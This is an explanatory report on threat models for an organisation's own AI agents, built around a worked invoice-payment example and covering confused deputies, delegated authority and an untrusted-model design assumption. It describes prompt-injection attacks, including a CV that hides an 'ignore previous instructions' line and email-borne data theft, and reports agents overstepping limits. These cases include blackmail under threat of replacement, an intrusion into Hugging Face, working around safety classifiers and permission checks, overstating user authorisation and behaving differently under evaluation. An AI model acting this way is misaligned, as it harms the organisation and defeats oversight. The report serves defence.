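# Threat models for the trust placed in an organisation's own AI agents

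## Internal AI agents and the people, systems and agents that trust them

An internal AI agent is a language model that an organisation runs with tools, credentials and some freedom to choose its own steps. Organisations use these agents to answer staff questions, sort email, write software, look up records and make payments. In each case, a person or system depends on the agent. For example, an employee acts on its answer, a database accepts its login, or another agent carries out its request. A threat model for that dependence states what the organisation protects, from whom, under which assumptions and with which controls.

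### How an agent works

A language model only produces text, and the software around it, known as the harness, acts on that text. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or the name of a tool and the inputs to give it. If the model names a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same cycle. This cycle matters for security because tool results add text to the prompt during the job that nobody had seen when the employee gave the instruction, and that text can change what the agent does next.

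Tools are ordinary software functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. Memory is text that the harness stores and puts back into later prompts. It lets an agent pick up last week's work, but a false entry can also keep shaping the agent's behaviour long after its source has disappeared. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this risk.

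Credentials are the keys or tokens an agent uses to get into other systems, and they may belong to the agent or to an employee. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports a security vendor's finding that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' own credentials, where the usual identity controls miss them.

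An agent can also pass part of a task to a sub-agent, which has its own prompt and often its own tools. Some systems create sub-agents by themselves while they run, according to guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote jointly with the US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK cyber agencies. Designers can also set a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, so that a person doesn't have to start the work each time.

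### The invoice example

Suppose a company runs three agents that between them can pay a supplier. A cleaning firm emails an invoice for £12,400 as a PDF. The employee who ordered the cleaning tells the assistant agent to settle it. From there the work goes as follows:

1. The assistant agent reads the PDF and extracts the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the bank account.
2. It asks the records agent whether the invoice matches an order and a completed job, and which bank account the company has on file.
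3. The records agent queries the supplier database and replies.
4. The assistant agent sends the payments agent a request to pay.
5. The payments agent prepares the payment in the payments system and writes a short summary for the finance manager, who approves it or refuses.
6. The payments system sends the money, and the assistant agent tells the employee that the job is done.

Each agent has its own key and a different set of permissions.

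| Agent | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant agent | The employee's mailbox and files | Send email for the employee; send requests to the other two agents |
| Records agent | Supplier details, orders, records of completed work | Answer queries; it cannot change any record |
| Payments agent | Payment requests and the list of approved suppliers | Prepare any payment; release payments of up to £10,000 without a person |

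The finance manager has to approve anything above £10,000, so a person sees this invoice but would not see one for £9,000.

Agents already process invoices and approve payments in production, according to *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), a training workshop built around a fictional vendor-management system. One of the failures it lists is an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the description contained the words "CFO pre-approved".

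### Identity, permission and injected instructions

NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, and authorisation as the permission a system grants such an entity to use a resource. The payments system authenticates the payments agent by checking its key. It compares the amount with the £10,000 limit to determine whether the agent is authorised to release the money alone. An agent can pass the first check and fail the second. It can also pass both while doing something nobody at the company wanted, because neither check covers how the agent came to make the request.

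Prompt injection exploits that gap. It is text placed in what a model reads that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text to the agent. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will later look, such as an email, document or code repository (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model does so.

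SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by passing the user's text to the database through a separate channel, where it can never be interpreted as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for current language models, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. The employee's instruction and the supplier's PDF are both just text in the prompt. Training can make a model favour the employee's part, and filters can catch some attacks, but David C thinks it quite possible that the problem will never go away entirely.

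Training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection, but it has helped agents less. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI found in August that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against its model GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one hidden attack succeeding in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.9623²⁰, or about 54%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a guide to the order of magnitude. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of business workflows from November 2026, recorded successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security vendor and has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's own numbers.

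A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that deserve different levels of trust, so something has to check them. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives firewalls and connections to third-party services as everyday examples. Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, reports in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* that some students got stuck on the word "trust", and the new edition of his book just says "boundary". He also observes that people use the term for a place, the policy that should apply there, and the technical system that enforces the policy. With an agent, a designer can draw a boundary between the employee's instruction and the text of the PDF, and write a policy for it, but no system enforces that policy inside the prompt.

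NIST's *threat modeling* entry defines a threat model as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system. For internal agents, the system includes the people who read the agents' output, and the relevant assets and adversaries extend well beyond those involved in payment theft.

### Four relationships of trust

People rely on an agent's statements, systems accept its credentials, agents act on each other's messages, and the organisation relies on the model to follow its instructions as intended. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from the non-profit software-security project OWASP, has an entry close to each of these. Keeping the relationships separate is useful because a good reason for one kind of trust is often no reason for another.

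**People and statements.** An agent reports to a finance manager that an invoice matches an order, the work is complete and the account is the one on file. If the manager approves the payment based on this summary, they are trusting that it is true and omits nothing that would change the decision. The best justification for that trust would be evidence the manager can inspect without going through the agent, such as the order itself in the supplier database. A measured record of accuracy on this kind of question would also help justify it, but confident prose should not. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that developers typically train models to produce output resembling what people rate highly, and not to recognise when a question lies beyond their knowledge. Access to the right database does not fully solve this, since an agent may still answer from what the model learned in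 training without indicating that it has. An attacker can also deliberately exploit people's deference to an agent. Microsoft, summarising the OWASP list, describes the abuse of users' trust and "authority bias" to obtain unsafe approvals.

**Systems and credentials.** When the payments system accepts the payments agent's key, it relies on two assumptions. The first is that only the agent holds the key. Good key management can justify this assumption, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that it often fails where organisations leave keys unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents. The second is that the company wants whatever the agent requests within its permissions, which cryptography cannot establish. In an example from the Directorate's guidance, an agent that installs security patches has broad rights to write to the file system. An insider asks it to apply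 a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the insider had no right to touch them. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. The agent's identity was genuine, so justifying the trust would have required narrower permissions or a check on whose request the agent was carrying out.

**Agents and messages.** The payments agent receives a message that the records match and that it should pay £12,400 to a certain account. The agent depends first on the message's authenticity, which NIST's *Glossary* defines as "the property that data originated from its purported source". An attacker on the network might forge or alter such a message, or resend an old one. Message authentication guards against forgery and alteration because, as IEEE's *Authentication* explains, it verifies the claimed source of information and that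 nobody changed it in transit. A unique number or a time limit on each message can guard against resending.

The payments agent also depends on the message being correct, and an authentic message can be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents in which partial failures cause some agents to invent outputs that downstream agents accept as true. Every message in that chain could carry a valid signature. The payments agent would be justified in trusting the content only if the claim were checked separately, for instance if the payments system looked up the account number in the supplier database.

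**The organisation and the model.** The organisation relies on the model to pursue what its instructions meant, even when there is no attacker and only the right people and systems hold the keys. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they cause restarts. A much larger failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) treats that accidental intrusion as a sign that organisations should think about their agents somewhat as they think about insiders with legitimate access.

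Security engineers have long called the part of a system on which everything else depends the "trusted computing base", a term that the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* connects with the "trust" in "trust boundary". Engineers normally try to keep that part small and test it thoroughly. A language model is neither small nor easy to test, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, so passing tests justifies less confidence than it would for ordinary software. Reducing the need to trust the model is more dependable than relying on tests. The £10,000 limit helps only because the payments system enforces it, whatever the model outputs. If the company had written the limit into the payments agent's prompt instead, a mistaken or hijacked model could ignore it.

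### Where the subject ends

A threat is in scope here if the harm depends on the trust that people, systems or agents place in the organisation's own agents. This excludes plenty of AI-assisted fraud, which has nothing to do with those agents. The Frontier Model Forum separates the security of agents from the use of agents to mount attacks, and Booth and colleagues similarly leave external agents from untrusted sources out of their initial project. The following four cases illustrate what is in and out of scope.

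This report does not cover fraud in which the company's own agents play no part. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write a convincing email to the finance manager, who trusts it and pays a false invoice by hand.

The same criminal instead emails the employee, including hidden text that makes the assistant agent search the mailbox for confidential messages and forward them. This attack is within scope, even though the attacker is an outsider, because it works through access that the company gave to its own agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts were used to steal data through an AI assistant. A single email could attempt both tricks, one on the human reader and one on the agent.

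In the third case, a program poses as the payments agent, either with a stolen key or under a name so similar that other agents send it supplier details. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the use of a legitimate-looking name "squatting". This case is within scope because the impostor exploits trust in the company's real agent, even though it is not itself the company's agent.

In the last case, an employee asks an agent how to change a setting and follows its answer, which is wrong even though nobody tampered with the agent. This happened in an incident at Meta. The case belongs in the threat model, although some people would call it a reliability problem and leave it out because there is no adversary. The employee usually cannot tell whether an attacker or an ordinary error produced a bad answer, and an independent check before acting would catch either.

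## What the organisation must protect, and from whom

An agent that can pay invoices puts the organisation's money at risk, but a theft usually begins with the loss of something else. To steal £9,000 through the payments agent, an attacker must first gain the use of its authority, copy its key, or get somebody at the company to believe a false statement. A threat model has to list these earlier losses too, because preventing them prevents the theft.

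### Six assets

Delegated authority is the power to act that the company has lent to an agent. When the payments agent releases money alone, the money leaves the company just as it would if the finance manager had sent it. The company loses control of this authority when someone else decides how the agent uses it, even if the agent still holds its key and its permissions haven't changed. That person can then do any harm the permissions allow, which may be more than the designer had in mind. For example, the £10,000 limit applies to each payment, so unless the payments system also caps the daily total, an attacker who controls the agent's output can have it release £9,900 repeatedly.

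Credentials deserve a separate entry because a thief who has one no longer needs the agent. The thief can use the credential from their own computer, even after the organisation has switched the agent off, until someone revokes it.

Internal confidentiality concerns who inside the company may see what. Only a few people should be able to read salaries, disciplinary files or redundancy plans. An agent with wide read access can expose this information to other staff without any data leaving the network, so software that monitors outgoing data would not detect it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Someone who asks it for a free slot on Thursday might learn that the finance director is seeing an insolvency lawyer.

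Records and decisions have integrity when nobody has improperly changed them and they rest on true information. The records agent cannot alter the supplier database, so the records are fairly safe from it, but the decisions are not. If it replies that the cleaners have finished a job when they haven't started it, the finance manager approves a bad payment even though the database is still correct. A false entry in the database would do longer-lasting harm, because other people and agents would read it later, and correcting it would not reverse the decisions they had already made.

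Attribution is the ability to establish which agent acted, for whom and on whose instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that approve payments together, each handling a small part of the work. When a payment turns out to be wrong, investigators cannot tell from the scattered logs which agent or design choice was responsible. The company may then withdraw access from the wrong agent, or blame an employee whose credentials an agent was using. Complete logs also carry a risk, because they include any email the assistant agent read, and anyone who can open the logs can read that email.

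Finally, people should rely on an agent no more than its reliability warrants. If they rely on it more, their approvals stop working as checks. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies personnel security methods to AI, suggests that users may be more likely to over-trust a model that is usually right than one that is obviously unreliable. A long run of correct answers can then let one very damaging false answer through. Making an agent more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

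### Where failures come from

An outsider who plants text has the least access of anyone and may know nothing about the company's agents, but can attack many targets at once without choosing a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

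A malicious insider starts with much more access than an outsider. They can learn an agent's limits by using it, and try different wordings for weeks while appearing to do their job. They can also write in places that agents read, such as shared folders and order descriptions. In the invoice example, the employee who ordered the cleaning could agree with the supplier to split the £12,400 bill into two of £6,200, each below the amount at which a person has to review it.

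A colleague with fewer permissions than an agent can get restricted data through it without meaning any harm. For example, a curious junior employee might ask the records agent what another department pays its suppliers. The database would have refused the employee, but it accepts the agent's key, and the agent passes on the answer. The model's judgement is a weak defence, since a colleague can claim to have permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

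A compromised tool or sub-agent is dangerous because the designer has already approved it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose permissions the organisation reviewed only at launch. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses and so gains the agent's privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, which appear in the audit log as a trusted agent's normal work. A filter on incoming email would not have stopped the attack, because it came from inside the workflow.

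Honest mistakes can cause harm without an attacker. An administrator might connect an agent to the wrong folder, an employee might attach last year's invoice, or the model might misread a digit. Mistakes in permissions matter most because they increase the harm that every other failure can do.

The last source is a model that pursues aims nobody gave it. This includes ordinary behaviour, such as bypassing a broken check to finish a task that an employee assigned, and the more speculative case of a model with a lasting goal of its own. A company may never find out which it is dealing with, and in either case it needs to stop the action before debating the cause.

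### How far an agent resembles a human insider

Security teams have long dealt with trusted people who cause harm, and they may be inclined to treat AI agents as another kind of insider. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

Legitimate access is the feature of human insiders that applies best to agents. Neither has to break in, because the organisation has given both access to things it values. Martin and Mercer also compare human insiders by how far an outsider directs them, how well they hide, and when they first became inclined to cause harm, and these questions make sense for agents too. A model may arrive with a flaw that its developer missed or that someone planted, or it may change after deployment because well-meaning staff keep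 editing its prompt. Access tends to grow for both insiders and agents, as employees keep old permissions when they change jobs and agents gain new ones when staff connect them to more systems. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent might even persuade an administrator that it needs more access to do its work, a request administrators often get from people.

Betrayal fits agents less well, since a payments agent that follows hidden text in a PDF has not turned against anyone. The UK's national authority for personnel security removed betrayal from its definition of an insider in 2023, and now includes anyone who has or had authorised access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer observe that this makes everyone an insider. That may be a nuisance when looking for a few dangerous employees, but the wider definition seems better for agents because it directs attention to access, and nobody has to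 decide whether a language model is capable of betrayal.

The comparison starts to fail with motive. Investigators look for debts, grievances or contact with a hostile state, but an agent has no bank account or resentful conversations with colleagues to examine. Martin and Mercer judge a person's trustworthiness by four qualities, and find that three of them (integrity, competence and consistency) transfer reasonably well to AI. The fourth, benign intentions, is less clear-cut because training data and instructions shape what a model does.

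A model is in one respect easier to vet than a person, because it can be questioned indefinitely. Martin and Mercer think that with enough resources it might be possible to evaluate one in a day. Interpreting the results is harder. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, so readers cannot tell whether the model acts better or worse when it does not detect a test.

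The vetted model is also soon replaced. Anthropic published its results for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. A company that took three months to vet Fable 5.1 would have finished after Fable 5.2 came out.

Deterrence works on people because they fear dismissal, prosecution and disgrace, but it hardly transfers to AI agents. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable, and that there is no agreement on who should answer for it instead. A company can write a threat into an agent's prompt, but that only adds text. The company can still deter people from misusing an agent, provided its records show who gave the instruction.

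A hundred agents running the same model with the same prompt are likely to share the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool the rest, which is less likely with a hundred human clerks. This makes the inboxes the agents handle an attractive target. Sharing a model also helps with defence, because an incident at one company is evidence about the same model everywhere and a single repair can cover all the copies. An organisation gets neither benefit when another firm discovers a dishonest clerk.

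Limiting access and dividing sensitive tasks between people are therefore the personnel security practices most worth borrowing. Controls that depend on judging character or threatening punishment are much less useful.

### The untrusted-model assumption

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, take the case for limiting access to its conclusion. They ask designers to imagine that an attacker chooses everything an agent's model outputs. In a well-governed system, that agent still cannot exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it or use a stolen credential away from the workload it belongs to, and its actions still leave a record that investigators can trace. This is the untrusted-model assumption. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. It has to stand on the argument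 for it, which has five premises:

1. Text from an attacker can take control of what a model outputs.
2. A model can also overstep its instructions when nobody is attacking it.
3. The company cannot reliably tell, before or during the work, when a model's output has gone wrong in these ways.
4. The output triggers actions that matter, and nobody can reverse some of them.
5. Ordinary software outside the model can limit those actions whatever the output is.

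If all five premises are true, the company should put its important limits in that outside software and design them as if an adversary had written every output. The last two are easy to accept, because payments and deleted files clearly matter and the £10,000 limit in the payments system already works this way. The first three need evidence.

Dantuluri and Sundi still trust the software that checks identities and permissions, and they assume that attackers cannot break the cryptography. They exclude the model from the trusted components because it is the one most exposed to attack. They write, "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." That overstates the point a little, since a model that resists most attacks does make a company safer, but it is a sensible rule for deciding where to put the limits.

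### Attackers can still hijack current models

The most favourable recent figures come from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, selected from public competitions. According to Anthropic's system card, a single attack against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other developers' models, the success rate after fifteen attempts was 9.2% for the most resistant and between 24% and 53% for most. On these figures, an organisation's choice of model greatly affects how often attacks succeed.

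But the benchmark consists of known attacks, and real attackers can adapt. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. It therefore also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan's software had refined on the same scenarios, and a browser test with attacks first developed against an older Claude model. The added safeguards check tool outputs before the model acts on them, and in the browser test they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

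| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
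| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | 0%; 0 of 110 |

The number of scenarios broken at least once is often more informative than the share of successful attempts, since an attacker may need only one success. Against the stronger coding attacker, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios broken at least once fell only from 38 to 36.

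When a safety classifier flags a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding results, every success by the stronger attacker came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is a good result for Fable 5.1, but it is less reassuring for a company using it, which might choose an agent for one model's robustness and have another model answer some of its requests.

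Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection if they keep trying. That reasoning fits a stranger sending an email, but it applies poorly to a malicious insider, who may know the system well and have good reason to use it two hundred times.

### Models sometimes overstep without an attacker

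The best-known early evidence is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers placed models from several developers in fictional companies, gave them business goals and access to email, and then created a conflict, for instance by announcing that another model would replace them. Models from every developer sometimes did harmful things such as blackmailing people or leaking secrets. This at least weakens Martin and Mercer's earlier view that an AI was unlikely to become hostile solely because its organisation was about to retire it. However, the scenarios were artificial and left the models few good options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

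The evidence since then includes real incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Agents did so despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. No outsider had told them to, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated test would score them.

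Milder cases occur in ordinary office work. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched sub-agents with permission checks switched off. These events made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. That rate could still mean up to 100 cases per million completions, and it excludes any the monitoring missed.

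The same system card gives reasons to doubt that a company would notice in time. External evaluators, not Anthropic's internal evaluations, caught some recent incidents, including one in which the model read files outside its permitted environment. Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task undetected. Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring, but it does not show that the model hides things in normal use.

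### Will better training make the assumption unnecessary?

Training has made models more resistant to prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. In September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two of 14 scenarios, or about 14%, with 200 attempts per scenario. The tests may differ in other ways, but that is a large improvement in seven months. OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, an organisation might reasonably question paying for controls against a disappearing problem.

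Models' resistance to prompt injection has not improved steadily. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reported an outside analysis which found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable regressions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 then reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. A company that updates its models every few months cannot assume that each new model will be at least as resistant as the last.

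Attackers improve as well. VentureBeat's February figures included a coding test in which all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 failed, even without safeguards. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker was succeeding in nearly every coding scenario it tried against several newer Claude models. The models were different and the tests probably were too, so the results do not measure a decline. However, they do show that a test with no successful attacks is weak evidence of how a model will perform against attackers built later.

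Training can also create the problem it is supposed to solve. Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related behaviour had spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from future training runs. An organisation that buys access to a model could not have found the fault itself.

Even a good model would leave some risk at scale. If one hidden instruction in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who reaches a thousand agents can expect about one success. Better training makes such successes rarer, and limits outside the model determine how much damage each one can do. Those limits also apply to honest mistakes and to colleagues asking for things they should not see, problems that would remain even if prompt injection disappeared.

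### Does the assumption give up useful autonomy?

The more serious worry is that an agent designed on the assumption that its model has been hijacked won't be able to do anything useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies already advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out the payments agent.

The untrusted-model assumption concerns what enforces the limits, and the agent can still choose its own steps within them. The payments agent may decide which invoice to handle first, how to match an unclear reference and when to ask for help. The payments system only has to enforce the list of approved suppliers, the amount for each payment and a daily total. Companies have long placed similar limits on trusted staff, such as requiring a second signature for large transfers. Firm limits might even permit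 more autonomy, since the company can work out its greatest possible loss before letting the agent act alone.

However, someone has to write and maintain the limits, and for a trivial action the effort may exceed any likely loss. If the assistant agent sometimes picks the wrong meeting room, apologising is less work than adding a control.

The limits also cannot prevent every harm. Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorisation broker on this assumption, but no permission check can stop a hijacked agent from writing a false summary for the finance manager. Permission checks don't make broad authority safe either. If the assistant agent may read the whole mailbox and email anyone, its permissions also let it forward the mailbox to a stranger.

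How much autonomy the agent loses under the assumption therefore depends on whether the company can state in advance what authority a task needs. The company can do this for paying an invoice, which involves one supplier, one account and one amount, but it mostly can't for "deal with my inbox while I'm away", because the employee does not know what will arrive. The company then has to restrict what the agent may do with an unexpected message, ask a person to approve some actions, or accept that whoever controls the agent's output can use everything the employee gave it.

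## Delegating authority to an agent, and the confused deputy problem

Delegation means giving an agent limited authority to act for someone while the agent and that person both remain identifiable. The agent usually has permissions of its own, so it works with authority from two sources. This can cause harm when the software that checks the agent's requests cannot determine which authority a request is using. Programmers encountered this problem decades before language models.

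### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Tymshare kept it in a directory called SYSX. The incident went as follows:

1. A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
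2. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To make that possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
4. The company's billing file, BILL, was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
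5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed.
6. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem by four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The definition does not require the deputy to malfunction or the user to be malicious.

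The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the licence. The same thing can happen to an agent when an administrator connects it to another system.

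To fix the problem, Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which authority to use for each request. The compiler could then use the customer's authority to open the debugging file, and the request would fail if the customer had named BILL. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, including some unrelated to files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

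### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is a form of ambient authority, which means permissions that apply to whatever a program does, whoever caused the request. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to SYSX, but not who had chosen the file. An agent's key often works the same way. In the invoice example, the payments system checks the payments agent's key and the amount, so it would treat a request that began with the finance manager the same as one that began with hidden text in a PDF.

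Hardy's answer was to make each request carry the authority it uses. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. In a capability system, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each customer would give it a capability for their own output file instead of typing a name. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, so the compiler would not need to check permissions.

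Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog, traces the idea of capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Programmers use something similar every day. UT Austin's *25 Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a file descriptor, which is a program's handle to one particular open file. Hardy was not a neutral source, because he worked for Key Logic, which built an operating system on capabilities. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Most companies deploying agents will have to add them this way, because their databases and payment systems already use permission lists.

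Capabilities prevent only some of this confusion in agents. If the assistant agent has only a capability to pay one invoice to the account on file, text in the PDF cannot make it pay another account. But if it has one capability for reading the employee's mailbox and another for sending email, the model decides how to combine them, and hidden text can influence that decision. The compiler's code at least had separate instructions for writing statistics and debugging output, whereas a model has everything it reads in one prompt.

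### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

The hypothetical procurement agent from the previous section is also a confused deputy. It comes from guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The organisation gave the agent broad access to avoid delays, and other agents gradually came to rely on its output. The attacker who had compromised one of its tools then used carefully worded requests to make the agent do things an ordinary user could not.

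The agent's broad access corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the natural-language request corresponds to the file name. In both cases, the organisation granted more access than the job needed because it was convenient.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure involving several agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which only requires reading. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment tool accepts the request. By then, nothing in the request shows that it came from an email.

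*Authorization Architectures* also lists ways this differs from the operating-system case. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and authority passes through people, agents and services that may each have information about only part of the chain. The malicious request also arrives inside a document, whereas Hardy's customer had to type it as an explicit command. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so a sub-agent tends to treat another agent's request as approved.

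The agencies recommend checking identity and permission again for every request. In another of their scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permission decisions made at start-up, and keeps calling account-management functions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. Checking each request would help there, but the check must also test the right thing. If the payments system checks only whether the payments agent may prepare payments, the agent will pass every time, however often the check is repeated.

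### Calculating effective authority

A better question is whether an action is within what the requester may do, what the agent may do and what the task needs. Together these define the agent's effective authority:

E = R ∩ A ∩ T

R is the set of actions the requester may take, A is the set the agent may take, and T is the set the task needs. The symbol ∩ means "intersection", so an action is in E only if it is in all three sets.

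Leaving out R produces the ordinary confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user cannot open the HR database, but the agent can, so it answers. Leaving out A would let a senior employee make any agent powerful by asking it for something. Leaving out T would give an agent every permission it shares with the employee, even for a trivial job.

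In the invoice example, suppose the employee may see their own department's orders and suppliers, and may have payments prepared for orders they placed. They may not release money. For the £12,400 cleaning invoice, the sets are:

| Agent | R: the employee may | A: the agent may | T: the task needs | E: effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Use their own email and files; ask the other agents for help with their own orders | Use the employee's email and files; send requests to the other agents | Read this invoice; ask the other agents about it; tell the employee the result | The same as T |
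| Records | See their department's orders and suppliers | Read all suppliers, orders and completed work | Read this order, its completion record and the supplier's account | Read those three items |
| Payments | Have payments prepared for their own orders | Prepare any payment; release up to £10,000 | Prepare and release £12,400 to the account on file | Prepare that payment |

For the assistant agent, R and A are almost identical, so the restriction comes from T. T excludes forwarding the mailbox to a stranger, which both the employee and the agent could otherwise do. For the records agent, R and T both exclude other departments' suppliers. The payments agent cannot release the money under this calculation, and the finance manager's approval supplies the missing authority.

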